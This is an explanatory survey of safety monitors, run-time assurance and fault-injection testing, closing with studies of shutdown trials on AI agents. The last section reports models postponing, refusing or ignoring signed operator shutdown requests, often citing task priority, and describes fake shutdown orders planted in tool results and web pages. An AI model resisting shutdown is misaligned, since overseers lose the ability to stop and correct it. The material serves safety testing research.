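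One safety mechanism can cause a violation that another is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate mechanisms for avoiding the ground and for staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers are imminent, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross into forbidden airspace while doing so. Separate mechanisms are easier to verify individually, but the part that chooses between them then needs more verification.

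There must be a safe state that the backup can bring the machine to and where the machine can stay. This is the hardest assumption to meet for many AI systems.

All four assumptions concern the machine's body and surroundings at least as much as the AI. In the example, the safe set depends on the motor, the brakes and the road. Engineers can therefore verify the run-time assurance mechanism separately from the AI, but not separately from the machine. The mathematical model also has to match the machine that engineers build. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this match among the tests of good formal evidence.

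### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can make these assumptions an explicit part of the argument. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they write a contract for each part that states what the part guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For the delivery vehicle, the argument is:

1. If readings are accurate and at most 0.1 seconds old, and the vehicle keeps to its limits on acceleration, braking and delay, the mechanism guarantees that the vehicle never hits the wall.
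2. The vehicle meets those conditions.
3. Therefore the vehicle with its mechanism never hits the wall.

The first step is mathematics, and engineers need to do it only once. The second step is the joint testing that remains, in which engineers measure the brakes on wet roads, record the age of sensor readings while the computer is busy, and look for any way to command the motor without going through the switch. They do not need to know how often the AI drives at walls or what kinds of hazard it creates, so the problem of changing coverage does not arise. In terms of the "possibly perfect" theorem, the proof reduces the chance that the mechanism has a design fault, and these tests check the proof's assumptions.

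Sometimes each part relies on the other. A distance sensor may be accurate only below 25 meters per second, while the monitor can keep the vehicle below that speed only if the sensor is accurate. This apparently circular argument is sound if both conditions hold at the start and each part's guarantee for the next moment relies only on what the other has done so far.

Contracts also help when a system has many parts, because checking every combination of their states quickly becomes impossible. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) avoids this by deriving each component's switching rule from that component's assumptions about its environment.

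A finite test may still miss the longest delay or the weakest braking. Engineers can add a margin, or have the monitor check some assumptions during operation. Hobbs and colleagues mention "heartbeat" signals, which show that a component is still running, and checks that incoming data fall within a reasonable range. The delivery vehicle can brake if a reading is too old, which makes the mechanism safer but adds false activations.

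Even a very thorough proof leaves assumptions that are worth testing. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer took a version of zlib, a data compression library, that had a correctness proof in the language Lean, and fuzzed it, meaning they ran it on many generated inputs. The fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which the compiled program relies. The verified code itself had no memory errors in 105 million executions, and both bugs that the test found lay outside the proofs, according to the results quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026).

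### When stopping is not safe

A ground vehicle can usually reach a safe state by parking. A fixed-wing airplane cannot stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Circling is safe only while the airplane has fuel, so it mainly gives someone time to take over.

A two-legged robot may fall over when someone cuts its power, because with its motors off the slightest push would topple it. If its center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor and it is leaning by one degree when the power goes off, it would be leaning by 20 degrees about a second later, even if its legs stayed rigid. A power cut-off that makes a fixed robot arm safe could therefore make this robot fall on someone nearby.

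A better backup would lower the robot into a crouch before turning off the motors. Engineers may be able to prove that this works from a certain range of postures, but the maneuver needs power, sensors and a working computer. That makes the mechanism much larger than a relay, and it cannot help if the battery is dead.

Whether a vehicle in traffic can stop safely depends on the people around it. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over can also injure someone, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. To choose a good place to stop, the backup has to recognize an empty shoulder and detect people near the car, which probably requires a trained vision system. The designer has to choose between a simple backup that engineers can prove will stop the car, sometimes in a bad place, and a more capable one whose behavior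 they cannot fully prove.

An AI agent can be in a similar position halfway through a transaction. For example, an agent moving a traveler to a later flight may have canceled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one when an operator presses the kill switch. If the agent stops at once, as specified, it leaves the traveler without a ticket.

One remedy, based on the Simplex idea, would be to limit the safe set to states from which simple, verified software could either undo the transaction or finish it. Before the agent cancels the old ticket, the monitor would check that the airline is holding a seat on the new flight. If someone then stops the agent, the backup software could buy that seat. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes "rollback hooks", which reverse an agent's actions, among the safeguards for agents. Rollback can restore a file or a database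 entry, but it cannot undo an email that someone has already read.

Most current monitors for agents check fewer steps ahead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. A Simplex-style guarantee would have to cover the whole path to a safe state, but when an agent deals with other companies, its operator does not control all of that path.

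### The falling price of proof

Formal proof used to take so much work that engineers used it only for small, critical programs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change these economics. A language model can write a proof, and a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects it if any step is invalid. The model can then try again, so its mistakes use computing time but do not make the final proof less reliable.

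In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The company's Claude model wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The average is about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

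The two projects proved different things, so their costs are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. Claude's proofs show that certain programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A compression library that never crashed but returned the wrong data could still pass, unless one of the internal checks caught the error.

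Even so, a safety monitor with a few thousand lines of code should now take much less work to prove correct than it would have when the seL4 team did its work. Engineers could also repeat the proof after each change to the monitor, which weakens one reason for keeping it very simple. More of the remaining work would be writing the right specification. AI is less dependable there, because a proof checker cannot detect whether a rule expresses what people meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a valid proof could give engineers false confidence.

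### Why these proofs do not cover a language model's behavior

Engineers could in principle prove that the software running a language model never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. They would learn almost nothing from that proof about what the model writes or does, because that depends on billions of numbers set during training.

Verification also needs a specification. Programmers can define precisely what counts as reading past the end of a block of memory, but nobody has a comparable definition of helping someone plan a crime, since the same chemical advice may be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another.

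Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks used as controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues say the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous guarantees. Five years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still described complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach, and therefore recommended the Simplex architecture.

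Engineers can more easily prove limits on an agent's actions than on its reasoning or words. A rule-based layer like the one Moon and Varshney verified could guarantee that an agent emails only addresses on an approved list, but not that the emails are honest. If engineers add a trained classifier to judge the text, they must again estimate coverage.

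## Simulation experiments with changed systems and injected faults

When engineers cannot prove that a mechanism works with every possible controller, they have to measure its coverage, which may change whenever the controller does. They can measure that change in a simulator by running the same system at several stages of its training, with and without the mechanism, and counting the crashes. They can also inject a fault and check whether the mechanism still works.

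### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Terrosi and colleagues tested their objection to the multiplication argument in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error, and the researchers saved a copy at each of five stages of training. The safety monitor was ordinary software with no machine learning, and the researchers never changed it. It used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to track objects ahead and estimate how fast the car was approaching them. It triggered emergency braking if the car was getting too close to stop in time.

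Each of the five networks drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes through a simulated city with four traffic levels and four random variations. The default traffic level was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

A fair comparison with and without the monitor took some care. If the monitor could brake at any time, an early false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard that had caused the original crash. The researchers therefore worked in steps:

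1. They let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, and recorded its actions.
2. They replayed the trip with the monitor watching but unable to brake, and counted its alerts as false activations.
3. If the original trip had ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before it.
4. They counted the crash as prevented if the car avoided the collision.

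In the default traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42 percent, but the monitored car became no safer. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 network crashed 26 percent less often than the stage 2 network when both drove without the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both had it.

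Across the four traffic levels, the monitored car averaged 0.154 crashes per kilometer at stage 2 and 0.174 at stage 5. Multiplying the new hazard rate by the old coverage figures would have given a stage 5 prediction of 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

The extra crashes came from hazards that the monitor could not handle. On the same averages, training raised these from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometer, while reducing the hazards that the monitor could handle from about 0.45 to 0.24.

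The simulated car drove very poorly, crashing about once every 3.4 kilometers in default traffic even at stage 5. A network this immature probably changes its behavior far more between training stages than a commercial self-driving system does between updates. The five networks also came from a single course of training, so the experiment cannot show how often such reversals happen. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, and conclude only that a safety argument cannot assume it is rare. That is enough to refute an argument that applies an old coverage figure to a new controller.

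In this setup, the monitor could unrealistically prevent accidents but never cause them. It raised false alerts in 0.4 to 1 percent of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that would mean one every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread. A real car that braked that often would be nearly useless, and other cars might hit it from behind. Terrosi and colleagues point out that this could create another kind of reversal. A better controller might learn bold maneuvers that it could complete safely if the monitor didn't interrupt them with an emergency stop.

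They also ask what would happen if developers tried to make the controller safer by training it on the monitor's alerts. This could well reduce coverage further, because the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor is good at detecting.

The monitor was still useful. It prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage and traffic level, and the monitored car was much safer at stage 5 than at stage 1.

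### What a monitor does for the whole system

Coverage does not measure the work that a system loses when its monitor interrupts it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* measures this loss as availability cost, alongside safety gain and residual hazard. To calculate the three measures, engineers score each run once for safety and once for progress on the task. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, so engineers can also calculate the share that the monitor removed.

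The researchers tried the measures on a simulated car with an automatic brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its vision system detected someone in the danger zone. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran 53 simulations, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

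| Measure | Scored by vision errors caught | Scored by accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

When scored image by image, the monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard, and its false alerts did little harm. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percent. The loss was so much larger over whole runs because one false alert ended the run. In a run of 220 images, a single false alert at image 44 eliminates four-fifths of the trip. The simulation overstated the monitor's benefit by having the car stop instantly, and overstated the lost driving time by never letting the car drive on afterward.

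A stricter monitor can make a system less safe. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studies a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. A neural network labels each part of a photograph taken from about 50 meters up as road, building, tree and so on, then proposes landing spots that avoid roads and buildings. It uses a lower-resolution version of the photograph to save time. The monitor examines the best spot at full resolution and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects every spot, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

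The researchers compared this basic check with stricter versions on 70 photographs, both in their original state and with simulated faults. The strictest version also treated uncertain areas as dangerous and ran the network several times to measure its uncertainty. With a camera fault that shifted some of the pixels, the two versions performed as follows:

| | Basic check | Strictest check |
|---|---|---|
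| Unsafe spots rejected | 70% | 82% |
| Safe spots rejected | 14% | 27% |
| Safety gain | 0.134 | 0.053 |
| Extra time per photograph | 2 seconds | 42 seconds |

The strictest check caught unsafe spots better but improved safety less than half as much. It also rejected many safe spots, so the drone had to use a worse one or the parachute, which might bring it down on a road. The extra 40 seconds would further endanger a failing drone, and the safety gain does not account for this risk.

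Strictness was not always harmful, since a moderately strict check produced the highest safety gain when the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs. On average, every version of the monitor improved the choice of landing spot under every fault. But detection scores alone were not enough to rank the versions, because the ranking depended on what the drone did after a rejection.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* reaches a conclusion similar to that of Terrosi and colleagues. Its measures describe a monitor only in combination with a particular model and operating conditions, and the same monitor may perform differently with another model. The pedestrian and drone studies are not fully independent confirmations, because they come from largely the same group of researchers in Toulouse and both concern vision systems.

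### How fault injection works

The smoke and shifted pixels in these experiments are examples of fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce a fault to see whether a mechanism responds as it should. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a fault, the root cause, from a failure, the resulting departure from correct service. A fault can stay hidden for a long time if other parts of the system compensate for it. The survey describes a cycle in which engineers study past incidents, inject similar faults, repair the weaknesses they find and test again.

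Suppose a company runs an AI agent on three servers and has a kill switch for it. The specification requires that the agent take no outside action later than two seconds after the command, and that it not start again until a person allows it. A test could go like this:

1. The testers choose a fault, such as a lost stop message.
2. They choose the place, for example the connection to the second server.
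3. They choose the moment, perhaps while the agent is updating a customer database.
4. They start the agent, press the kill switch at that moment and confirm from the logs that the message really was lost.
5. They compare the agent's behavior with the specification. If the second server is still changing records after five seconds, the kill switch has failed the test.
6. They repeat the run without the fault, to make sure that the fault caused the difference.

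The timing of the fault matters because the same lost message may be harmless when the agent is idle. Step 4 guards against tests in which the kill switch appears to tolerate a fault that never occurred.

Researchers have had a standard framework for such tests, called FARM, since the 1990s. The name stands for faults, activations (the normal work the system does during the test), readouts (what testers record) and metrics (what they calculate). Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) adapted FARM in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* to test three monitors for image classifiers.

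Their results show why testers need runs without faults. On normal pictures of traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Adding a monitor lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the monitor, because the monitors canceled so many correct answers. A test that used only faulty images would have missed this drop. The classifier was small and simple even for 2021, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

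For a mechanism that has to stop an AI agent, at least five faults are worth injecting.

| Fault | How testers can cause it | What a good design does |
|---|---|---|
| Lost stop signal | Discard the message on its way to one server | Notices the missing confirmation and cuts that server's network access |
| Late stop signal | Hold the message back for several seconds | Lets the agent's permissions expire unless something renews them |
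| Crashed monitor | End the monitor's process, or freeze it | Stops the agent when the monitor no longer responds |
| Partial stop | Make one helper process ignore the command | Checks for remaining processes and ends them |
| Automatic restart | Leave the usual restart software running | Treats the stop as final until a person lifts it |

Yu and colleagues list lost and delayed network messages among the common faults of AI services. Even a short delay can matter, because an agent that sends 20 requests per second would send 60 more during a three-second delay.

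A frozen monitor can be harder to handle than a crashed one because its process still exists, so software that only checks that the process is running will report no fault. A better test is to send the monitor a known hazard from time to time and see whether it raises an alert.

Automatic restart is an example of an interaction effect, a behavior that appears only when two components run together. Many companies use software that restarts any program that ends unexpectedly. Tested separately, the kill switch passes if it ends the agent, and the restart software passes if it restarts a program that has ended. When both run together, the restart software may treat the stop as a crash and bring the agent back.

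Advocates of separate testing could reply that none of these five tests needs the real AI model. A simple dummy program that sends requests and starts helper processes would also reveal the restart problem. This suggests that much joint testing has to include the software around a model but not the model itself, in which case a new model would not invalidate the results. But the dummy is a fair substitute only if it does everything the real agent might do. If a new model starts helper processes on another company's computers, and the dummy never did, the old test of partial stops no longer covers the agent.

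Testers also have to choose realistic faults. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the faults existing tools can simulate and the failures AI systems have had in practice. A mechanism that withstands every fault a tool can simulate may therefore still be vulnerable to common ones.

### Faults injected into a robot

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large recent study, shows how much testers need to record to interpret an injected fault correctly. The researchers injected faults into two AI policies, programs that turn camera images into movements, while each controlled a simulated two-armed robot. The six tasks included passing a block from one hand to the other, hammering and opening a microwave. The robot had no kill switch or safety monitor, so the study tested only the controlled system, but the method would also work for a stopping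 mechanism.

The researchers took their faults from published reports of unsafe robot behavior. There were eight kinds:

- hiding the target object from the camera
- deleting the target from a written instruction
- swapping two roles in an instruction
- moving an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a command to the gripper
- delaying the commands to one arm
- changing when one hand lets go during a handover

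Not every fault suited every task, and only one policy could read instructions. That left 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault.

For each run, the researchers recorded whether the fault occurred, whether it exposed the robot to the intended danger, whether the robot broke a safety rule, and whether it completed the task. In the first experiment, the fault occurred in all 1,600 runs, but the robot faced the intended danger in only 1,230. It broke a safety rule in 699 of those runs but not in the other 531. The researchers also made 1,600 control runs in which the injection changed nothing, and their checks reported no false safety failures.

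These distinctions matter when testers calculate coverage. Suppose engineers gave the robot a safety monitor that prevented half of the 699 violations. Its coverage would be 50 percent. But 78 percent of the 1,600 runs would end without a violation, and a careless tester might report that figure as the monitor's success rate, even though most of those runs would have ended safely without the monitor.

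In a second experiment, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule along the way in 82 of EAST's 515 valid tests (16 percent), so task completion was a poor sign of safety. In one case, the researchers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container." The robot first released the container in the wrong place, but the simulator later marked the original task as complete. The rule in this case counted any release more than five centimeters off target horizontally, or three centimeters vertically, as a violation. Not all of the violations were serious, so the 16 percent is not a rate of dangerous accidents.

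Tian and colleagues also compared EAST's systematic choice of tests with two alternatives, allowing each method 600 tests spread over five rounds.

| Method | Combinations with valid results in each round, out of 74 | Distinct patterns of safety failure found |
|---|---|---|
| EAST | 63 | 27 |
| Random choice among suitable faults | 53 to 59 | 39 |
| First suitable fault on a list | 12 | 8 |

EAST covered the most combinations, but random choice found more kinds of failure. Someone writing a safety argument would probably prefer EAST, because it shows clearly what the testers have and have not tried. A team looking for unexpected failures might do better with random choice, or with both methods.

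All of these experiments took place in simulation. Contact forces, sensors and command timing differ on a physical robot, and Tian and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether the results carry over.

### How many combinations to test

EAST injects one fault at a time, but some failures occur only when several conditions are present together. A kill switch might stop an agent that has either automatic restart or saved login details, but fail to stop one that has both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent with ten on/off settings has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible configurations, and each additional setting doubles that number.

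Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small group of settings instead of every full configuration. In pairwise testing, each pair of settings must appear in all four states: both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off. Ten settings form 45 pairs, so there are 180 pair states to cover. Because a single test covers 45 of them at once, six well-chosen tests are enough. With the settings labeled A to J, one solution is:

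| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Every setting is off in Test 1, so it covers the both-off combination for every pair. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, so any two settings are on together at least once. No two settings are on in the same three tests, so each is also on at least once while the other is off.

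These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three settings are on together. Suppose A lets the agent delegate work to other agents, F turns on automatic restart, and J saves login details. If the agent survives a stop command only when all three are on, the six tests will miss the failure because none of them combines all three. Tests 2, 4, 5 and 6 each include two of the three.

More tests close this gap. Ten settings form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible states, which makes 960 in total. Six tests can cover at most 720 of these. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research center, gives a set of 13 tests that covers all 960. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe free tools that produce such sets for larger groups of settings.

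The method relies on the observation that most failures in ordinary software involve only a few settings. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40 percent of failures came from a single value and another 30 percent from a combination of two. Pairwise tests could therefore have found about 70 percent of the failures. Three-way tests could have found almost 90 percent, because that share involved three values or fewer. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, by Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, likewise reports that almost all defects come from interactions of a few settings.

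It is less certain that this pattern holds for AI agents. An agent's behavior depends on the wording of its instructions, the contents of its memory and the pages it reads, none of which is an on/off setting. Testers can turn some of these into settings, such as a short or long memory, but they have to guess which differences matter, and a covering set of tests doesn't protect against conditions they leave out.

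Agents are also harder to test because they may behave differently in two identical runs. Ordinary software usually fails every time the same conditions occur, so one run of each configuration is enough. But if an agent evades a stop command in 10 percent of runs under a certain configuration, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. By the formula for failure-free tests, 29 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Six configurations would then need 174 runs, compared with 29,696 for all 1,024 configurations.

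A list of settings also leaves out the order of events. A stop command may work before an agent hands a task to another agent and fail just afterward, even though every setting is the same. Ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million different orders. Testers can cover both orders of every pair of events with far fewer runs, but they will again miss failures that need three or more events in a particular order.

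### Why component results do not add up to a safe course of action

In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on testing AI agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should judge an agent by its trajectory, the whole sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes, including when it asks for help and when it stops. An agent can use each tool correctly and still use the tools in the wrong order, pass through a dangerous state on the way to a good result, or fail to recover from an error.

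An agent that handles refunds might have a guardrail that blocks any refund above $100. Testers could confirm that the payment tool pays the right amount and that the guardrail blocks every request above that limit. The agent could still pay the same customer $90 forty times, for a total of $3,600. Every component would have worked as specified, including the guardrail, because each payment was below the limit.

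Engineers can fix this case by having the guardrail track the total paid to each customer, and they can verify the new rule separately. The fault was arguably in the specification, but engineers have to think of a rule before they can specify it. An agent with dozens of tools can cause harm through many sequences of permitted actions, and running the complete system is one of the main ways to find which sequences need a rule.

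Testers also cannot tell from an agent's reliability on single steps how reliable it will be over a long task. If an agent performs each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time. The true figure could be much better or much worse, because an agent may notice and correct its mistakes, or it may store a false conclusion in memory and repeat it in every later step.

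Mirto and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary tests work poorly for agents. An agent can act differently from the same starting point, so a successful run may not be repeatable. Instructions such as "escalate appropriately" have no exact criterion for passing. Outside services change without notice, and an agent's memory grows, so a test result can become outdated even if the developers change nothing. Testers who have tried a kill switch only on a freshly started agent therefore have little evidence about whether it would work on one that has been running for months.

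Fault injection also becomes harder with agents. In a conventional system, testers can often follow an injected fault from one component to the next. In an agent, a false reply from a tool may change the plan, the changed plan may put a wrong entry into memory, and a person may then approve an action based on that entry. Testers can see that the run ended badly, but they may be unable to tell which component should have stopped it. Mirto and colleagues still recommend fault injection for limited purposes, such as corrupting tool replies or messages between agents. They also keep component tests for parts with predictable outputs.

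Their argument is better supported by reasoning than by measurement. The review counts and classifies papers without grading their quality, and its detailed case studies are constructed illustrations. Of the 262 papers, 175 used simulated environments and 54 used real ones. Only 14 were mainly about whether test results remain valid over time. Mirto and colleagues say that evidence about full trajectories of deployed agents is scarce, so nobody yet knows how often an agent with well-tested components fails as a whole.

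## Shutdown trials with AI agents

An operator can stop an AI agent by request or by force. A requested stop is a message that works only if the agent reads and obeys it. In an enforced stop, something outside the agent ends its process, blocks its credentials or cuts its connections, regardless of what the agent does.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared relying on a model to stop itself with having software stop it, using the same simulated task. Partway through the task, a notice to halt appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. When six models had to obey the notice themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23 percent), and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for 20 of the 28. When the software running the agent watched for the notice, it stopped all 120 runs, and it made no false stops in 60 runs without a notice. Munirathinam points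 out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the notice appears. The result shows that the software works but doesn't measure how the models behave.

### What each kind of test has to show

Under the philosopher Elliott Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem, an agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing the press, because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Under either definition, a test of a requested shutdown has to cover what the agent does before the request as well as after it.

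Such a test also has to separate noticing a request from obeying it. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking the health of a server when the notice arrived. None of 20 runs mentioned the notice when it appeared at the end of a command's output, but all 20 acknowledged it when the same text came as a message in the conversation. No agent stopped in either case, so a tester who looked only for an acknowledgment would have wrongly recorded 20 successes.

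To test an enforced stop, testers have to show that nothing the agent started takes effect afterward, which they can often do without an AI model. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop functions of six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small fixed programs in place of a model. In all six, a tool's action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled, so an email might go out after the operator believed the agent had stopped. In LangGraph, the same tool canceled cleanly in one mode but finished its work in another, and an operator would never see which mode it was running in.

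Time limits were less consistent. Three frameworks reported a timeout, but the action still went through afterward. A fourth reported the timeout only after the action was complete. The other two passed, and one of them, OpenAI's Agents SDK, passed partly because it did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt.

Khan then built a gate, outside the frameworks, that must approve each action before it takes effect. The gate blocked every violation in the tests, provided that no action could bypass it. This result supports testing enforced stops separately, subject to the same condition as Moon and Varshney's proof.

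### ShutdownMod: inserting a request into recorded work

Earlier experiments had found that some models resist shutdown, but they used a small number of purpose-built scenarios. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found a way to turn almost any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. They take a recording that includes the agent's instructions, its replies and the results from its tools.
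2. They cut the recording at a chosen point and give everything before the cut to the model under test, as if the model had done that work itself.
3. They add a shutdown request and record the response.

The recordings came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The researchers tested seven models with six requests at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

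A model might reasonably ignore a shutdown message that an attacker could have written. Each shutdown request therefore carried a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the controlling software to check the signature before deciding. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. The software blocked any further work the model attempted.

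The requests gave different reasons for stopping, and the reason affected how often models failed to comply:

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Human overseer orders an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduler issues a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
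| The team that wanted the task has canceled it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Canceling the task worked best in all three settings, perhaps because it leaves the agent nothing to finish. The least effective request varied between settings, so a test with one wording could easily miss a model's weak point.

The models differed more than the requests did. These are their non-compliance rates over all six:

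| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen disregarded about 1 in 100 requests on bug-fixing tasks and more than 1 in 9 on command-line tasks, so testing it only on bug fixing would have led someone to underestimate the command-line rate.

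A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the agents' stated reasons, which may not be the real causes. On Terminal-Bench, 39 percent called the request suspicious, although few of those agents had used the signature check. In the developer sessions, the most common reason was that the task came first (26 percent). On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason and carried on. Some agents said they were nearly finished, and others took the request as a deadline. After the budget warning, for example, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

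In the developer sessions, 19 percent of the non-compliant replies accepted the shutdown in words but chose the option to postpone it, so not every non-compliant reply was resistance. This was most common after the plain instruction to stop, which also produced Qwen's worst result in those sessions, 18 percent. Confusion about the options probably explains part of that figure. In the same sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after a successful signature check had confirmed the operator's identity.

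### What the signature check changed

Biyani and colleagues also ran the trial with unsigned requests and no way to check them. In another version, they planted a fake shutdown order in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. Stopping was then the wrong response, a false activation. On Terminal-Bench, the models stopped this often:

| Model | Signed request | Unsigned request | Planted order |
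|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 74% | 53% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72% | 93% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 71% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 96% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99% | 93% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | almost 100% | 96% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 94% | 77% | 1 of 32 |

When shutdown requests were unsigned, models that readily stopped for the operator tended to stop for an impostor too. Gemini obeyed 96 percent of the operator's requests and 26 of the 32 planted orders. Qwen ignored every planted order, but also nearly half of the operator's requests.

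The signed requests raised the stopping rate for six models and lowered it for DeepSeek. A fifth of DeepSeek's replies to these requests neither stopped nor continued the task, perhaps because the extra option made the required reply format harder to follow. The signature software could pass every test by itself and still make DeepSeek harder to stop, and engineers would find this only by testing the two together.

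### KILLBENCH: signals in the agent's surroundings

People other than an agent's operator may want to stop it. A website's owner, for example, may want to halt a stranger's agent that is collecting visitors' personal data, but has no access to the agent or the computer it runs on. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether text on a web page can stop such an agent. They gave agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and scanning sites for weaknesses, and placed a halt signal on the second page each agent visited.

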